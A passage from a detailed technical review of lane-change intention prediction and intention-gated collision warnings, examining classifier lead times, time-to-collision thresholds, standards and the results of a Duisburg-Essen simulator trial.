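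At each moment in the 7 s before a lane change, they average the probability that the classifier gives to the correct manoeuvre. Through these averages they fit a line, *â* = *b* + *ma* + *ε*, where *a* is the time since the start of the 7 s (or its logarithm) and *ε* is random scatter with standard deviation *τ*. The probability that the response exceeds a threshold *â*ₜₕ is then

POD(*a*) = 1 − Φ((*â*ₜₕ − (*b* + *ma*)) / *τ*)

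where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They set the threshold so that random noise exceeds it less than 1% of the time. The result is the first moment at which the probability reaches 90% with 95% confidence. For neural networks, with the data of all three test drivers combined, that moment came more than 3 s before the lane change.

The 3 s is the point at which the classifier's output, averaged over many lane changes, has clearly risen above the noise. This is a much weaker result than detecting 90% of lane changes 3 s ahead, because the threshold for the average can be very low. In the paper's worked example it is 0.02, which a classifier could reach by giving one lane change in ten a probability of 0.2 and the rest a probability of zero.

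The comparison between drivers is more informative. A second, more conservative analysis uses the detection rate at each moment as the response variable. The table shows how long before the lane change each classifier passed the test.

| Classifier and manoeuvre | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, left change | 6.5 s | 5.3 s | 2.2 s |
| Neural network, right change | 3.8 s | 2.3 s | 2.2 s |
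| Random forest, left change | 0.1 s | 2.3 s | not reached |
| Random forest, right change | 0.9 s | 2.2 s | 1.5 s |

For left changes, the neural network's lead time for the first driver is three times that for the third. Random forests, the best method in the 2019 comparison, give the latest predictions in nearly every case here. They also made almost no false predictions over the whole test drives, with rates of 0% for left changes and 0.35% for right changes, against 3% and 6.5% for the neural networks. The neural networks predicted earlier, but their rates would mean about 135 false windows in the illustrative hour.

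All of these figures are optimistic for two reasons. Rastin and Söffker trained four versions of each classifier and kept the one that did best on the test data, so the test was no longer independent. The classifiers also again had the turn signal as an input. Because the study had only three drivers, it is better evidence that people differ than of how early a typical driver's intention can be detected.

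### Predicting what other cars will do

Much of the recent research is about the lane changes of surrounding vehicles, which a self-driving car needs to anticipate. The software can use only the other vehicle's movement and the traffic around it, not the other driver's steering wheel, pedals or gaze, so the results don't transfer directly to a system that watches its own driver.

*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* used recordings of American highway traffic. Three seconds before the start of a manoeuvre, its network had F1 scores of 93.7% for lane keeping, 89.3% for left changes and 87.1% for right changes, and the scores rose as the manoeuvre came closer. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of predicted changes that are real. It is a better measure than accuracy when lane changes are rare, but it still depends on how common they are in the test data. The system with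 2% false alarms in the illustrative hour has an F1 of 56%, but it would score 96% with the same detection and false alarm rates if half of the windows contained lane changes.

*Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025) also found right changes harder to predict than left changes, at least further ahead, which matches the shorter lead times for right changes in the Duisburg-Essen work. A likely reason, where people overtake on the left, is that a slow vehicle ahead gives drivers a measurable motive for moving left, while the return to the right has no such clear trigger. The same study recommends a shorter maximum prediction time where false alarms would cause unnecessary evasive manoeuvres.

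Some published "predictions" can be made when the lane change is already well under way. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes a common test in which the last video frame may come just before the middle of the vehicle's rear reaches the lane marking. The lane change is nearly half complete by then, and the survey classes the task as late recognition.

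People are not much better at predicting lane changes. Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues (2020), in *The PREVENTION Challenge*, showed 72 participants video from real Spanish highways with one vehicle marked by a red box. Each person watched 30 clips, ten with a left change, ten with a right change and ten with neither, and pressed a key when they thought the vehicle was about to change lanes. On average they responded 1.2 s after the manoeuvre had begun and 1.7 s before the vehicle was halfway across the line. They averaged 1.85 errors on the ten lane-keeping clips, mostly because the vehicle had drifted a little within its lane, and 0.6 errors on each set of ten lane-change clips. Those who responded earliest made more errors.

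So human observers face the same trade-off between lead time and false alarms. The trained observers who predicted 97% of manoeuvres correctly were watching the driver, whereas these participants could see only the outside of a car. This is a good argument for putting sensors inside the cabin.

### From the simulator to the road

TU Dortmund's *Comparison of Real and Simulation Data on Lane Change Prediction* notes that recordings from real roads cover a great variety of situations but suffer from sensor noise and from vehicles hiding one another, while simulated data are "ideal". For example, the distance to the car behind is known exactly in a simulator, but a real car has to estimate it by radar, sometimes in rain and spray, and may fail to detect the vehicle at all. Accuracy in a simulator is therefore best read as an upper limit on accuracy in real driving.

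Plenty of road recordings exist. *Overtake Detection in Trucks Using CAN Bus Signals* (2025) mentions one public set with 7,960 trips by 98 cars. Several road studies in Gu's meta-analysis are much larger than the Duisburg-Essen experiments, and their results look good. Griesbach and colleagues, with 57 drivers and 1,748 lane changes, reached 94% for left changes and 100% for right changes about 3 s ahead. Leonhardt and Wanielik, with 60 drivers, reached 99.1% at 2 s. Li, with 50 drivers, reached 90% and 94%, but only half a second ahead.

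Gu's summary table has columns for accuracy and lead time but none for false alarms, so it doesn't show how often these systems would wrongly predict a lane change on an ordinary drive. It also misdescribes the data behind the Duisburg-Essen result of 99.9%, listing it as naturalistic driving data from ten drivers and 28 lane changes. The driving was in a simulator, and the 28 lane changes come from one driver's live test, not from the cross-validation that produced the 99.9%.

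When Gu pooled the studies, systems based on the car's own signals averaged about 92% accuracy, those that included data on the driver 89%, and those based on the traffic 88%. The confidence intervals overlap, and the analysis ignored lead time. Gu suggests that the car's signals scored highest because its movements are a strong cue once the manoeuvre is under way, rather than because they allow better anticipation.

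The most recent road result for the driver's own manoeuvres is much lower than the simulator figures. Karuppasamy and colleagues tested their video network on clips of real driving from the 2025 DAAD-X collection. Without gaze data, it chose the right one of seven manoeuvres in about 68% of cases. Adding a cropped circle of the road scene around the point where the driver was looking raised accuracy to about 74%, while drawing the gaze point on the full image gave only 72%. These results are not comparable with the 99% figure, because the network had seven possible answers instead of three and far less data on the car's movement. They also don't show how the network would behave during long stretches of uneventful driving, since each clip lasts only 7 to 15 s.

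The gain from gaze agrees with what McCall and colleagues found on Californian highways in 2005 using head movement. They measured accuracy at the point where the detection rate equals one minus the false alarm rate. At 3 s before the lane change, it was 86% with head movement and 77% without it, the same nine-point gain as at 2.5 s. In the Duisburg-Essen simulator, eye-tracking added almost nothing. The mirrors there appear on the same monitors as the road, so looking at one may take a smaller and less distinctive movement than in a real car.

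McCall and colleagues measured false alarms on a separate recording in which the drivers made no attempt to change lanes, so abandoned plans did not count as false alarms. Their system's 95% detection rate at 2.5 s came with a 5% false alarm rate. In the illustrative hour, that would be 19 correct predictions and 71 false ones. Raising the threshold would remove many of the false ones, but the system would then detect some lane changes later or miss them.

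## How does the predicted manoeuvre decide which warning appears?

A prediction that the driver is about to move into the left lane affects the system's messages only through a rule, called the gate. The gate can use the prediction to trigger a warning, suppress one that would otherwise appear, or change the timing or strength of one that would appear anyway. Real systems often combine these uses, but a wrong prediction causes a different fault in each.

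### Triggering, suppressing and retiming

With a triggering gate, the system gives no warning until it predicts a lane change, and only then assesses the traffic. *Research on the Influence of Vehicle Speed on Safety Warning Algorithm* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes this sequence for a system that monitors the car approaching from behind in the target lane. The simplest trigger is the turn signal. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), the current international standard for lane-change warnings, allows a system to detect vehicles without giving warnings until the driver signals. It also allows a system that is active whenever the ignition is on.

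A suppressing gate lets the warning through unless the system predicts that the driver's manoeuvre is intentional. It is usually used for lane-departure warning. In *Predicting Driver Lane Change Maneuvers Using Vehicle Kinematic Data*, Chen, Gabler and Sherony say the difficulty is telling an unsignalled lane change from ordinary lane keeping. They prefer an adaptive method to a fixed threshold because lane keeping varies between drivers and between roads. If the gate mistakes a drowsy drift for a lane change, the driver gets no alert.

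A retiming gate keeps the warning but makes it earlier, later, softer or louder. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2008), the first edition of the standard, describes a version with two warning levels. A vehicle in the wrong place triggers a cautionary warning, which may become more urgent if the driver signals, starts to steer towards that vehicle's lane or drifts in its direction. This is a crude intention-based warning, so Tanshi and Söffker go too far in writing that earlier studies had not used the intended lane change to decide when to warn. Their contribution is a learned prediction, tested with a reasonable number of drivers.

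Heine and colleagues want to use their estimate of the driver's next manoeuvre to give some warnings earlier, intensify the necessary ones and suppress the rest. For a yes-or-no decision, they set the probability cut-off for a left lane change at 78.4%. This gave the best balance of detections and false alarms when the inputs were the steering angle, its rate of change and the time until the car reaches the line.

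### The Duisburg-Essen thresholds

Tanshi and Söffker's rule is a table lookup. The predicted manoeuvre *m* selects a column, each surrounding vehicle *i* has a row, and the system warns about that vehicle if

TTC(*i*) < *θ*(*m*, *i*)

where *θ* is the threshold in the table, in seconds.

| Vehicle | Keep lane | Change left | Change right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Behind | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
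| Ahead, left lane | 3.5 | 5.5 | none |
| Behind, left lane | 3.5 | 5.5 | none |
| Ahead, right lane | none | none | 5.5 |
| Behind, right lane | none | none | 5.5 |

Tanshi and Söffker start from a 3 s safety standard, which they take from a study of drivers cutting in on real roads. For lane keeping, they use 3 s for the vehicle behind and 4 s for the vehicle ahead, with the extra second giving the driver time to respond. For a lane change, they add its average duration of 2.5 s to the 3 s standard. This makes 5.5 s, the figure in the paper's list of thresholds, although its text says 5 s. The simulator almost certainly used 5.5 s, because the approval thresholds are 2 s longer and come to 7.5 s for the same vehicles.

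The other numbers are based on judgement. Tanshi and Söffker asked four drivers with 10 to 50 years' experience which vehicles deserved a warning. The drivers recommended warning about vehicles in the intended lane and then, as an anticipatory warning, about vehicles in the driver's own lane. The paper doesn't derive the 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 s values, saying only that the thresholds should leave time to respond without being too early or too late. It also doesn't explain why lane keeping has thresholds for vehicles on the left but none for those on the right.

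The 2.5 s figure needs checking because other measurements of a lane change are about twice as long. In *A Study on Warning Timing for Lane Change Decision Aid Systems*, Wakasugi timed 831 lane changes on a Japanese expressway and found an average of 5.3 s, ranging from 3.1 to 8.8 s. The gap is probably a matter of definition, since in the Duisburg-Essen data a lane change ends when the centre of the car crosses into the new lane, whereas Wakasugi timed the whole movement. On his simulated path, a car that takes 5.3 s to change lanes is halfway across after 2.65 s. In a 3.5 m lane, however, its side reaches the line after about 1.8 s, so a threshold based on the car's centre allows the driver who is cutting in slightly too much time.

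### One car, two answers

Suppose the driver behind the lorry is doing 100 km/h and a car is 40 m behind her in the left lane at 130 km/h. The car is closing at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), so the TTC is 40 / 8.33 = 4.8 s. If the forest predicts that she will keep her lane, the threshold is 3.5 s and she gets no warning. If it predicts a left change, the threshold is 5.5 s and she gets a warning. If she pulled out anyway and neither car changed speed, she would cross into the left lane 2.5 s later with the other car 19 m behind and a TTC of 2.3 s.

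The prediction changes the outcome only for a short time. At this closing speed, the other car's TTC falls below 5.5 s when it is 46 m behind her and below 3.5 s two seconds later, when it is 29 m behind. Before those two seconds the car triggers no warning, and after them it triggers one, whichever of the two manoeuvres the forest predicts. For the vehicle ahead, the columns differ by only half a second. On the left, the rule therefore mostly changes the timing of warnings, and a missed intention delays a warning by up to 2 s without cancelling it. On the right, the prediction itself triggers the warning, so a missed intention means no warning.

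Any car that overtakes the driver on the left must pass through a TTC of 3.5 s. Under the published thresholds, every such car therefore triggers a warning, even when the forest has correctly predicted that she will stay in her lane. The intention estimate was supposed to remove these irrelevant warnings. The lane-keeping threshold may be justified in the test scenario, where half of the other vehicles drove aggressively and some cut in sharply. On an ordinary motorway, it would bring back much of the nuisance of an ungated monitor, with each warning coming only slightly later.

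The thresholds also assume that the prediction comes about 2.5 s before the driver crosses the line. If it comes 1 s before, a car in the left lane with a TTC of 5 s will still have a TTC of 4 s when she crosses. That meets the 3 s standard, but the system warns her anyway. Late predictions therefore lead to warnings that are late and more often unnecessary. Heine and colleagues' estimate of when the manoeuvre will happen would allow a better rule, with a threshold of 3 s plus the time remaining until the crossing.

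### What the driver sees and hears

The warning appears on a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road. The image shows the direction of the danger, and a voice says "collision risk". If several vehicles are below their thresholds, their warnings appear together. Each stays up for 2 s, again on the advice of the four experienced drivers, because the situation changes so fast at high speed that a longer display would be out of date. In the case above, the gap shrinks from 40 m to 23 m while the image is visible.

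Tanshi and Söffker argue that showing the direction makes the warning easier to understand and spares the driver from having to match it to her own view. The spoken words don't give a direction, so a driver looking at the mirror hears that there is a risk but has to look at the windscreen to learn where it is. The words are also the same for a car that is harmlessly overtaking and for one she is about to pull out in front of. ISO's 2008 edition is better in this respect because it requires the first warning level to be less urgent than the second. The Duisburg-Essen display doesn't distinguish a car from a lorry or recommend what to do, which Tanshi and Söffker list among its limitations.

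### Early warnings annoy, late ones don't help

Heine and colleagues call the underlying problem the warning dilemma. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to react, but it is also more likely to be unnecessary because the situation resolves itself or she is already handling it. She will experience such warnings as false alarms, which makes them less effective.

To find which times to collision (TTC) drivers accept, Wakasugi had fifteen people drive a total of 1,500 km on the Chuo expressway, overtaking slower vehicles and abandoning any lane change they judged risky. They completed 538 lane changes with a vehicle less than 100 m behind in the passing lane, and abandoned 266. No driver changed lanes with a TTC below 6.17 s or abandoned a change with a TTC above 9.98 s. Wakasugi concluded that a warning threshold of 6 s would in theory cause almost no nuisance, that 10 s would prioritise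 safety, and that warnings above 10 s would only annoy drivers.

He then asked how late a warning could come and still help, using a simulated driver who had already begun to steer. The system takes 0.3 s to issue the warning and the driver 0.89 s to respond, which is slow enough to cover 95% of people. The car moves at most half a metre sideways and starts to return 1.96 s after the steering began. Braking by the car behind gives nearly the same limit. To avoid a collision, its driver needs

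TTC > *T* + Δ*v* / 2*α*

where *T* is the delay before braking, Δ*v* the closing speed and *α* the deceleration. With a delay of 1 s, a closing speed of 30 km/h and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the limit is 2.04 s. Wakasugi therefore made a warning imperative below 2 s and recommended between 2 and 6 s. His simulation assumes that the system detects the lane change at the moment steering starts. A prediction one second earlier would leave that slow driver only about 0.2 s of steering to undo.

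The same formula seems to explain the standard's much shorter limits. Fu and colleagues report that the 2008 edition's TTC limits are 2.5, 3 and 3.5 s, rising with the closing speed. Its three classes of system cover closing speeds up to 10, 15 and 20 m/s, for which Wakasugi's formula gives 2.25, 2.9 and 3.5 s. The standard's limits are thus close to the last moment when the other driver can still brake, but drivers who want a warning want it much earlier. The table compares the thresholds for a car closing at 30 km/h, which is faster than about 90% of the approaching cars that Wakasugi recorded.

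| Threshold | TTC | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|
| Wakasugi, imperative | 2 s | 17 m |
| ISO, 2008 edition | 2.5 s | 21 m |
| Tanshi and Söffker, lane keeping predicted | 3.5 s | 29 m |
| Tanshi and Söffker, left change predicted | 5.5 s | 46 m |
| Wakasugi, least nuisance | 6 s | 50 m |
| Wakasugi, safety first | 10 s | 83 m |

A system that is always on can hardly use the longer distances, because it would warn about nearly every passing car. An intention estimate makes them usable by limiting early warnings to the few moments when the driver seems about to change lanes. But Wakasugi's drivers were attentive and had checked their mirrors, so a threshold that matches their choices mostly gives such drivers information they already have, and helps only in the occasional case where they have missed the car.

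### What time to collision leaves out

TTC assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed and path. It also gives little indication of the danger from a car that is very close but hardly gaining, or from one alongside at the same speed. Suppose a car in the left lane is 3 m behind the driver's rear bumper and doing 101 km/h to her 100. The gap closes at 0.28 m/s, so the TTC is 10.8 s. That is almost twice the 5.5 s threshold, so that car would not prevent the system from approving the manoeuvre. The published rule has no minimum distance, although the system measures distances and uses them to predict the manoeuvre.

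Moving back to the right raises the same problem. Once she has passed the lorry, the gap grows because the lorry is slower, so there is no time to collision to calculate. She could pull in 4 m ahead of it without a warning.

The standard handles this with two separate functions. A blind-spot warning covers the zones beside the car and depends on whether a vehicle is there, while a closing-vehicle warning covers the zones behind and uses time to collision (TTC). The 2026 edition defines TTC only for vehicles in those rear zones. Carmakers may sell either function alone, but the owner's manual must then state what is missing. Even the combined type needs a notice that it may not warn adequately of very fast vehicles, and the highest class only has to handle closing speeds up to 20 m/s. For a driver travelling at 100 km/h, that limit corresponds to a car approaching at 172 km/h, a speed she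 may meet on a German motorway.

A car that may itself change lanes is harder to deal with. Suppose the 130 km/h car is 40 m behind the driver in her own lane and the left lane is empty. Its TTC is still 4.8 s, but the threshold for a vehicle directly behind is 4 s, so she gets no warning. If the other driver also moves left to pass the lorry at the same moment, they end up in the left lane with the same 2.3 s that would have justified a warning had the car started there. Some of the drivers in the simulator raised this case and asked for warnings that anticipate what other vehicles will do. Tanshi and Söffker suggest combining their system with predictions of the surrounding cars' lane changes, and cite a simulation in which cars exchanged data by radio and near collisions fell by about 30%.

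Warnings based on TTC have another weakness in traffic jams, where small gaps are normal and drivers negotiate them. *Interaction-aware Lane-Changing Early Warning System in Congested Traffic* (2025) compares a TTC warning with one that accounts for how vehicles respond to one another. Peak braking and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) differed clearly from unwarned driving with the TTC warning, and much less with the interaction-aware one. The interaction-aware warning also improved traffic throughput by more than 4.75% over both the TTC warning and no warning. Similarity to unwarned driving suggests comfort but doesn't show that a warning works, because a useful warning should sometimes change what the driver does.

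### Thresholds that depend on speed

Fu and colleagues argue that a TTC of 3 s feels quite different at 40 km/h and at 120 km/h, so a fixed threshold warns too early at low speed and too late at high speed. Their alternative asks how hard the driver behind would have to brake. If that car is *d* metres back and closing at *v* m/s, the minimum safe deceleration is

*a* = *v*² / (2(*d* − *D* − *vT*))

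where *D* = 4.58 m is the smallest distance to keep and *T* = 1 s is the reaction time.

To set the limit, the researchers asked 35 drivers to hold a steady speed on cruise control while a faster car approached from behind. Each driver pressed a button at the last moment when a lane change still seemed safe, without making the change. At 60 to 70 km/h, a lane change at that moment would have required the approaching driver to brake at a median of 2.47 m/s². The median fell to 1.77 m/s² at 70 to 80 km/h, 1.29 m/s² at 80 to 90 km/h and 1.15 m/s² above 90 km/h. For a car closing at 30 km/h, these limits correspond to distances of 27 m, 33 m, 40 m and 43 m. At that closing speed, the driver in the example would get a warning about the car 40 m behind her if she were driving at 100 km/h, but not at 65 km/h.

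However, the paper's table of rules gives the limit for the highest speeds as 1.51 m/s², not 1.15. That value would shorten the distance to 36 m, and she would get no warning. The text describes a limit that falls steadily with speed, so 1.15 is more likely to be right. For cars slower than the driver's own, the rule uses a simple minimum distance of 4.8 to 5.5 m, depending on speed, so it would warn her if she pulled in 4 m ahead of the lorry.

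Fu and colleagues then tested the rule on ordinary driving, with 2,519 lane changes that drivers completed and 1,645 that they apparently wanted to make but put off.

| Rule | Agreement with drivers | Warnings in completed changes | No warning in abandoned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2008 edition | 79.8% | 0.05% | 51.3% |
| Braking limit, same at all speeds | 87.5% | 9.4% | 17.1% |
| Braking limit, adapted to speed | 92.8% | 7.4% | 7.1% |

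Adapting the threshold to speed lowered both error rates, which is good evidence that the right threshold varies with speed. The exact figures are probably optimistic, because Fu and colleagues chose the halfway point of the button presses after seeing how well it separated these same lane changes. The figures also measure agreement with the driver's own judgement, not with danger. The standard's limits look poor by that measure partly because drivers give up lane changes long before a collision becomes hard to avoid.

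### Thresholds that depend on the driver

Fu acknowledges that cautious and aggressive drivers would press the button at different moments. A limit at the halfway point is therefore too late for some and too early for others. One answer is to sort drivers by style. Tanshi and Söffker describe a simulator study that classified lane changes as aggressive, normal or cautious and adjusted the warnings to match. The risk of collision was lower, but the study had only three participants.

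*Building Driver's Trust in Lane Change Assistance Systems* proposes a system that estimates how uncertain the driver is about overtaking and adjusts the information it gives her. Such uncertainty slows a driver's reactions and can lead to dangerous lane changes. Adapting to it would address a weakness of rules based on traffic alone, which give the same message to a driver who has seen another car and to one who is hesitating because she can't judge its speed.

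A threshold adapted to an aggressive driver's habits will warn that driver later than others, so a designer would want a minimum, such as Wakasugi's 2 s, that applies whatever the driver's habits. Tanshi and Söffker gave each driver a personal forest to predict the manoeuvre but used the same warning thresholds for all 22. They call the shared thresholds a limitation and suggest several levels of warning for future versions.

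## Did drivers change lanes more safely with these warnings?

In the Duisburg-Essen trial, drivers who received intention-based warnings had fewer near misses than unwarned drivers with the vehicle ahead when they moved left, and with vehicles in the right lane when they moved right. But they did worse than unwarned drivers with vehicles coming up from behind when they moved left, which is the main danger that lane-change warnings are meant to prevent.

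### The drivers and the drives

Tanshi and Söffker recruited 44 drivers, only five of them women. The drivers were aged 20 to 35, with an average age of 27. They had 7.5 years of driving experience on average, ranging from about five months to almost 18 years. They reported driving an average of 257 km a week, but one driver's answer was 7,000 km, or 1,000 km a day. Without that answer, the average falls to about 100 km. Most of the drivers were young and drove fairly little, so the results may not carry over to older or more practised drivers. Tanshi and Söffker cite earlier work in which the effect of directional warnings depended on experience and gender, but five women are too few to check for a gender effect.

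Half of the 44 drivers, the system group, received the warnings and approval images. The other half, the control group, drove the same road with no assistance. The system group came to the laboratory twice. On the first visit they spent ten minutes getting used to the simulator and then made the half-hour drive that trained their personal models. The control group came only for the second visit, which lasted about two hours and was much the same for both groups, with a ten-minute practice followed by three drives of 25 to 30 minutes each.

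The simulator had a fixed base, so drivers felt no movement when they braked or steered. Five screens covered 270° of the view. The foggy road had three lanes in each direction, and the aggressive half of the traffic overtook with a TTC of only 2.2 to 3 s to the vehicle in front. Tanshi and Söffker wanted plenty of dangerous moments because they needed the system to give warnings so that they could study drivers' responses. That is reasonable when each person drives for less than 90 minutes, but the near misses in the trial can't be used to estimate how often drivers would have them on an ordinary motorway.

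### How the trial measured safety

For each manoeuvre and each surrounding vehicle, Tanshi and Söffker calculated a violation ratio:

violation ratio = Σ violations / number of times the driver performed the manoeuvre

A violation occurs when the TTC to that vehicle falls below a chosen threshold. If a driver makes 40 left changes, and in six of them the car behind in the left lane has a TTC below 4 s, the ratio for that car is 6 / 40 = 0.15. Tanshi and Söffker preferred this ratio to the lowest TTC of the drive because the lowest TTC would reflect only a single moment. They started from the warning thresholds and lowered them in half-second steps to find where the two groups differed. They treated a TTC below 1 s as a near miss or an accident. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, that is a gap of less than 5 m.

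Dividing violations by the number of manoeuvres avoids penalising people who change lanes often, but it can make a cautious driver look less safe. Suppose an unwarned driver makes 40 left changes with four violations, a ratio of 0.10. If a warned driver skips 15 easy changes and makes only 25, three of them with violations, the ratio is higher, at 0.12, even though there are fewer violations. The ratio is also hard to interpret for lane keeping, because Tanshi and Söffker don't explain what counts as one lane-keeping manoeuvre.

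The researchers compared the groups with t-tests, which measure the difference between two averages relative to the spread within each group. They counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The table compares the system group with the control group.

| Vehicle | Keeping the lane | Changing left | Changing right |
|---|---|---|---|
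| Ahead | no gain | fewer near misses | worse |
| Behind | no gain | worse | no significant difference reported |
| Ahead, left lane | no gain | no significant difference reported | no warning |
| Behind, left lane | no gain | worse | no warning |
| Ahead, right lane | no warning | no warning | fewer near misses |
| Behind, right lane | no warning | no warning | fewer near misses |

Most near misses happened in right changes, so the gains there came where there was most room for improvement. Tanshi and Söffker conclude that drivers are more careful when they move left. According to the abstract, the trial showed a reduced risk of collision in left and right changes, though not in lane keeping. The abstract omits the three significantly worse results.

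The warnings also seem to have helped more with vehicles the driver could see through the windscreen. Two of the three significant results for vehicles ahead were improvements, compared with one of the three for vehicles behind. Six results are too few to establish a pattern, but the results for vehicles behind were poor. Drivers tend to miss vehicles beside and behind the car, which is why blind-spot monitors cover them.

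### Did the drivers ignore the warnings?

Tanshi and Söffker read the three worse results as a sign that drivers mostly ignored the warnings about those vehicles. They suggest that the drivers may not have trusted the system, may have preferred different thresholds or may have been too busy with the aggressive traffic. These reasons are plausible, but ignored warnings can't fully explain the results. A driver who ignores every warning should drive like someone who gets none, so the system group would have matched the control group. Because the system group did worse, its drivers must have differed from the control group to begin with or changed how they drove.

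A driver who expects to hear "collision risk" may come to rely on the warning, check the mirror less carefully and take silence as a sign that the lane is free. If the prediction then comes late, the driver hears no warning until the car is already moving across. According to New Atlas, a study of US driving data found that driver-assistance alerts change how people drive, often for the worse. The violation ratio could also rise because drivers give up easy lane changes.

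In left changes, the worse result for the car directly behind is less alarming than the others because the driver is leaving that car's lane. A short time to collision matters much less there unless that car pulls out too. This reasoning doesn't apply to the car behind in the left lane, because the driver is moving into its path.

Counting responses to individual warnings would help separate these explanations, but Tanshi and Söffker don't report how many warnings each driver received or how often the driver abandoned the manoeuvre after one. The trial was meant to test whether intention-based warnings raise compliance, but it measured compliance only indirectly, through the gaps that drivers left. In the violation ratio, a lane change that a driver completed safely despite a warning counts the same as one that triggered no warning.

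### What the drivers said

The system group rated the warnings more favourably than their driving would suggest. In questionnaires after each drive, at least 75% said that the system was helpful, that the warnings were timely and that the warnings improved their awareness of the surrounding traffic. They gave only average ratings for whether the system improved their own performance. At the end, more than 70% said they would want it for everyday driving. Their views of the approval images were less favourable.

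These ratings have no comparison, because the control group had nothing to rate. The participants also knew the goal of the study beforehand, which may have made their ratings more favourable. Tanshi and Söffker's *Improved Situation Awareness with User Intention-Based Lane Change Assistant* (2025) focuses on situation awareness, but a driver can feel better informed and still change lanes unsafely.

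The most useful comment came from roughly 30% of drivers, about seven people, who said they had ignored some warnings because they were anticipating what the surrounding vehicles would do. Tanshi and Söffker give the example of the car directly behind, which might also pull out. The system doesn't warn about that car, so the example describes a missing warning, not an ignored one. The comment therefore points to two faults in the system, which warned drivers about movements they had already foreseen and didn't warn them about a movement that they could predict but it couldn't.

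### Warnings compared with no warnings

The bigger problem is that the comparison cannot show which part of the system produced the gains. The system group received windscreen images that showed the direction of the danger, a voice, approval images and an intention estimate that selected among them, while the control group received none of these. A system with the same images and no intention estimate might have done just as well. Testing the estimate's contribution would take a third group that saw the same images under one fixed set of thresholds, whatever the software predicted. That group would also be closer to people who drive cars with blind-spot monitors.

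Because of the extra visit, the system group had already driven the simulator for about 40 minutes, whereas the control group had only the ten-minute practice. Only 11 of the 44 participants had ever used a driving simulator, and judging gaps in a mirror drawn on a monitor takes some getting used to. Practice could explain some of the gains, and it could also explain some of the losses if it made drivers bolder. Giving the control group the same first visit would have removed this difference, but it would have taken about 22 more hours in the laboratory.

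Tanshi and Söffker don't explain how they assigned people to groups, and they give ages and driving experience only for all 44 people together. With groups this small, a few unusually cautious or reckless drivers in one group could noticeably shift its average.

Tanshi and Söffker also ran many tests and mention no correction for this. Twelve combinations of manoeuvre and vehicle have a warning threshold, and if the warnings had no effect, 12 independent tests would still give at least one significant result 46% of the time. They ran more than 12 because they repeated the comparison at successive thresholds. Testing from every warning threshold down to 1 s in half-second steps would take 94 tests, of which about five would be significant by chance. Chance alone would not usually make six of the 12 combinations significant, so the groups probably did differ, but one or two of the six may be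 false positives.

The study may just as easily have missed a real effect. With 22 drivers per group, a difference must be nearly 0.9 standard deviations for a t-test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and that would be a large effect for a warning system. The lane-keeping result is therefore weak evidence that the warnings don't affect lane keeping. Tanshi and Söffker also give no separate results for the three drives, so it's unclear whether drivers learned to use the warnings or grew tired of them over the 75 to 90 minutes. The findings apply directly only to Level 0 driving.

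### Trials that compare one system with another

*Building Driver's Trust in Lane Change Assistance Systems* tested an assistant that adapts to the driver's uncertainty against no assistance and against three systems that didn't adapt, a comparison the Duisburg-Essen trial lacked. All four systems shortened drivers' reaction times in the simulator, and drivers trusted and accepted the adaptive one most. This suggests that almost any reasonable assistance speeds up reactions, and that adapting it mainly increases trust and acceptance. That could still matter for safety if drivers keep a trusted system switched on for years, but a laboratory session can't show this. The assistant also didn't respond to a predicted manoeuvre, so the result is only suggestive for warnings triggered by one.

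Tanshi and Söffker credit the system in *Personalized Lane-Change Assistance System With Driver Behavior Identification* (2018), a three-driver study, with reducing the risk of collision. The researchers sorted drivers into types by clustering their recorded driving, trained a neural network to recognise the types, and designed warnings, path planning and vehicle control to suit each one. They tested the system in computer simulations and with people driving a simulator. They concluded only that it could meet the needs of different drivers "without sacrificing safety", and a study of three drivers could hardly support a stronger claim.

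*Evaluation of Infrastructure-based Warning System on Driving Behaviors* (2023) reports a larger trial of warning timing, in which 36 people drove through a simulated roundabout with different warnings and different levels of aggressive traffic. Earlier warnings made driving more comfortable and crashes less likely. This supports the argument that lead time is valuable, although almost every driver who arrives at a roundabout has to decide whether to stop or go, unlike on a motorway. The researchers also built a personalised model that accurately predicted this decision at the moment of the warning. They didn't use it to trigger the warnings, so the trial doesn't show that warnings based on predicted intentions would bring the same benefit.

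In *You Shall Not Pass*, Bauske and Fleig (2025) tested a warning for overtaking on country roads, where the danger is oncoming traffic. Once a second, the system calculates how far the driver would need to see to overtake safely, and it shows a "no overtaking" icon on the head-up display whenever the view is too short. It does not predict what the driver will do. In a virtual-reality simulator, 25 people completed 576 overtaking manoeuvres in 1,240 minutes of driving. They overtook more patiently with the icon, and also with a second version that added the distance to the next opportunity. The plain icon scored higher for usability and distracted drivers less than the second version, even though the predictions of sight distance were sometimes wrong.

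So a warning without an intention estimate can change behaviour even if it stays on for long stretches. But the icon appears only when there is a vehicle ahead, and a driver stuck behind a tractor probably does want to overtake, so this condition already screens out many drivers who don't intend to. On a motorway, a car in the next lane gives far less reason to assume that the driver wants to change lanes.

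Forecasting can make warnings better timed but more annoying. *TriDrive* (2026) forecasts the driver, the vehicle and the road together, and participants compared its warnings with those from the driver monitoring in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Ten of 14 people rated TriDrive's warnings as more appropriate, three rated the two systems equally and one favoured openpilot. Of the 12 people who rated the timing of both, eight preferred TriDrive's and none preferred openpilot's. But six of 12 found TriDrive more annoying, and none found it less annoying. Some complained of frequent warnings, loud sounds and not knowing what a warning was about. The researchers suggest warning only after the danger score has stayed high for a while, which would also suppress brief flickers in a lane-change predictor's output. They haven't tested this, and the wait would use up some of the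 lead time.

### Anticipating the other cars

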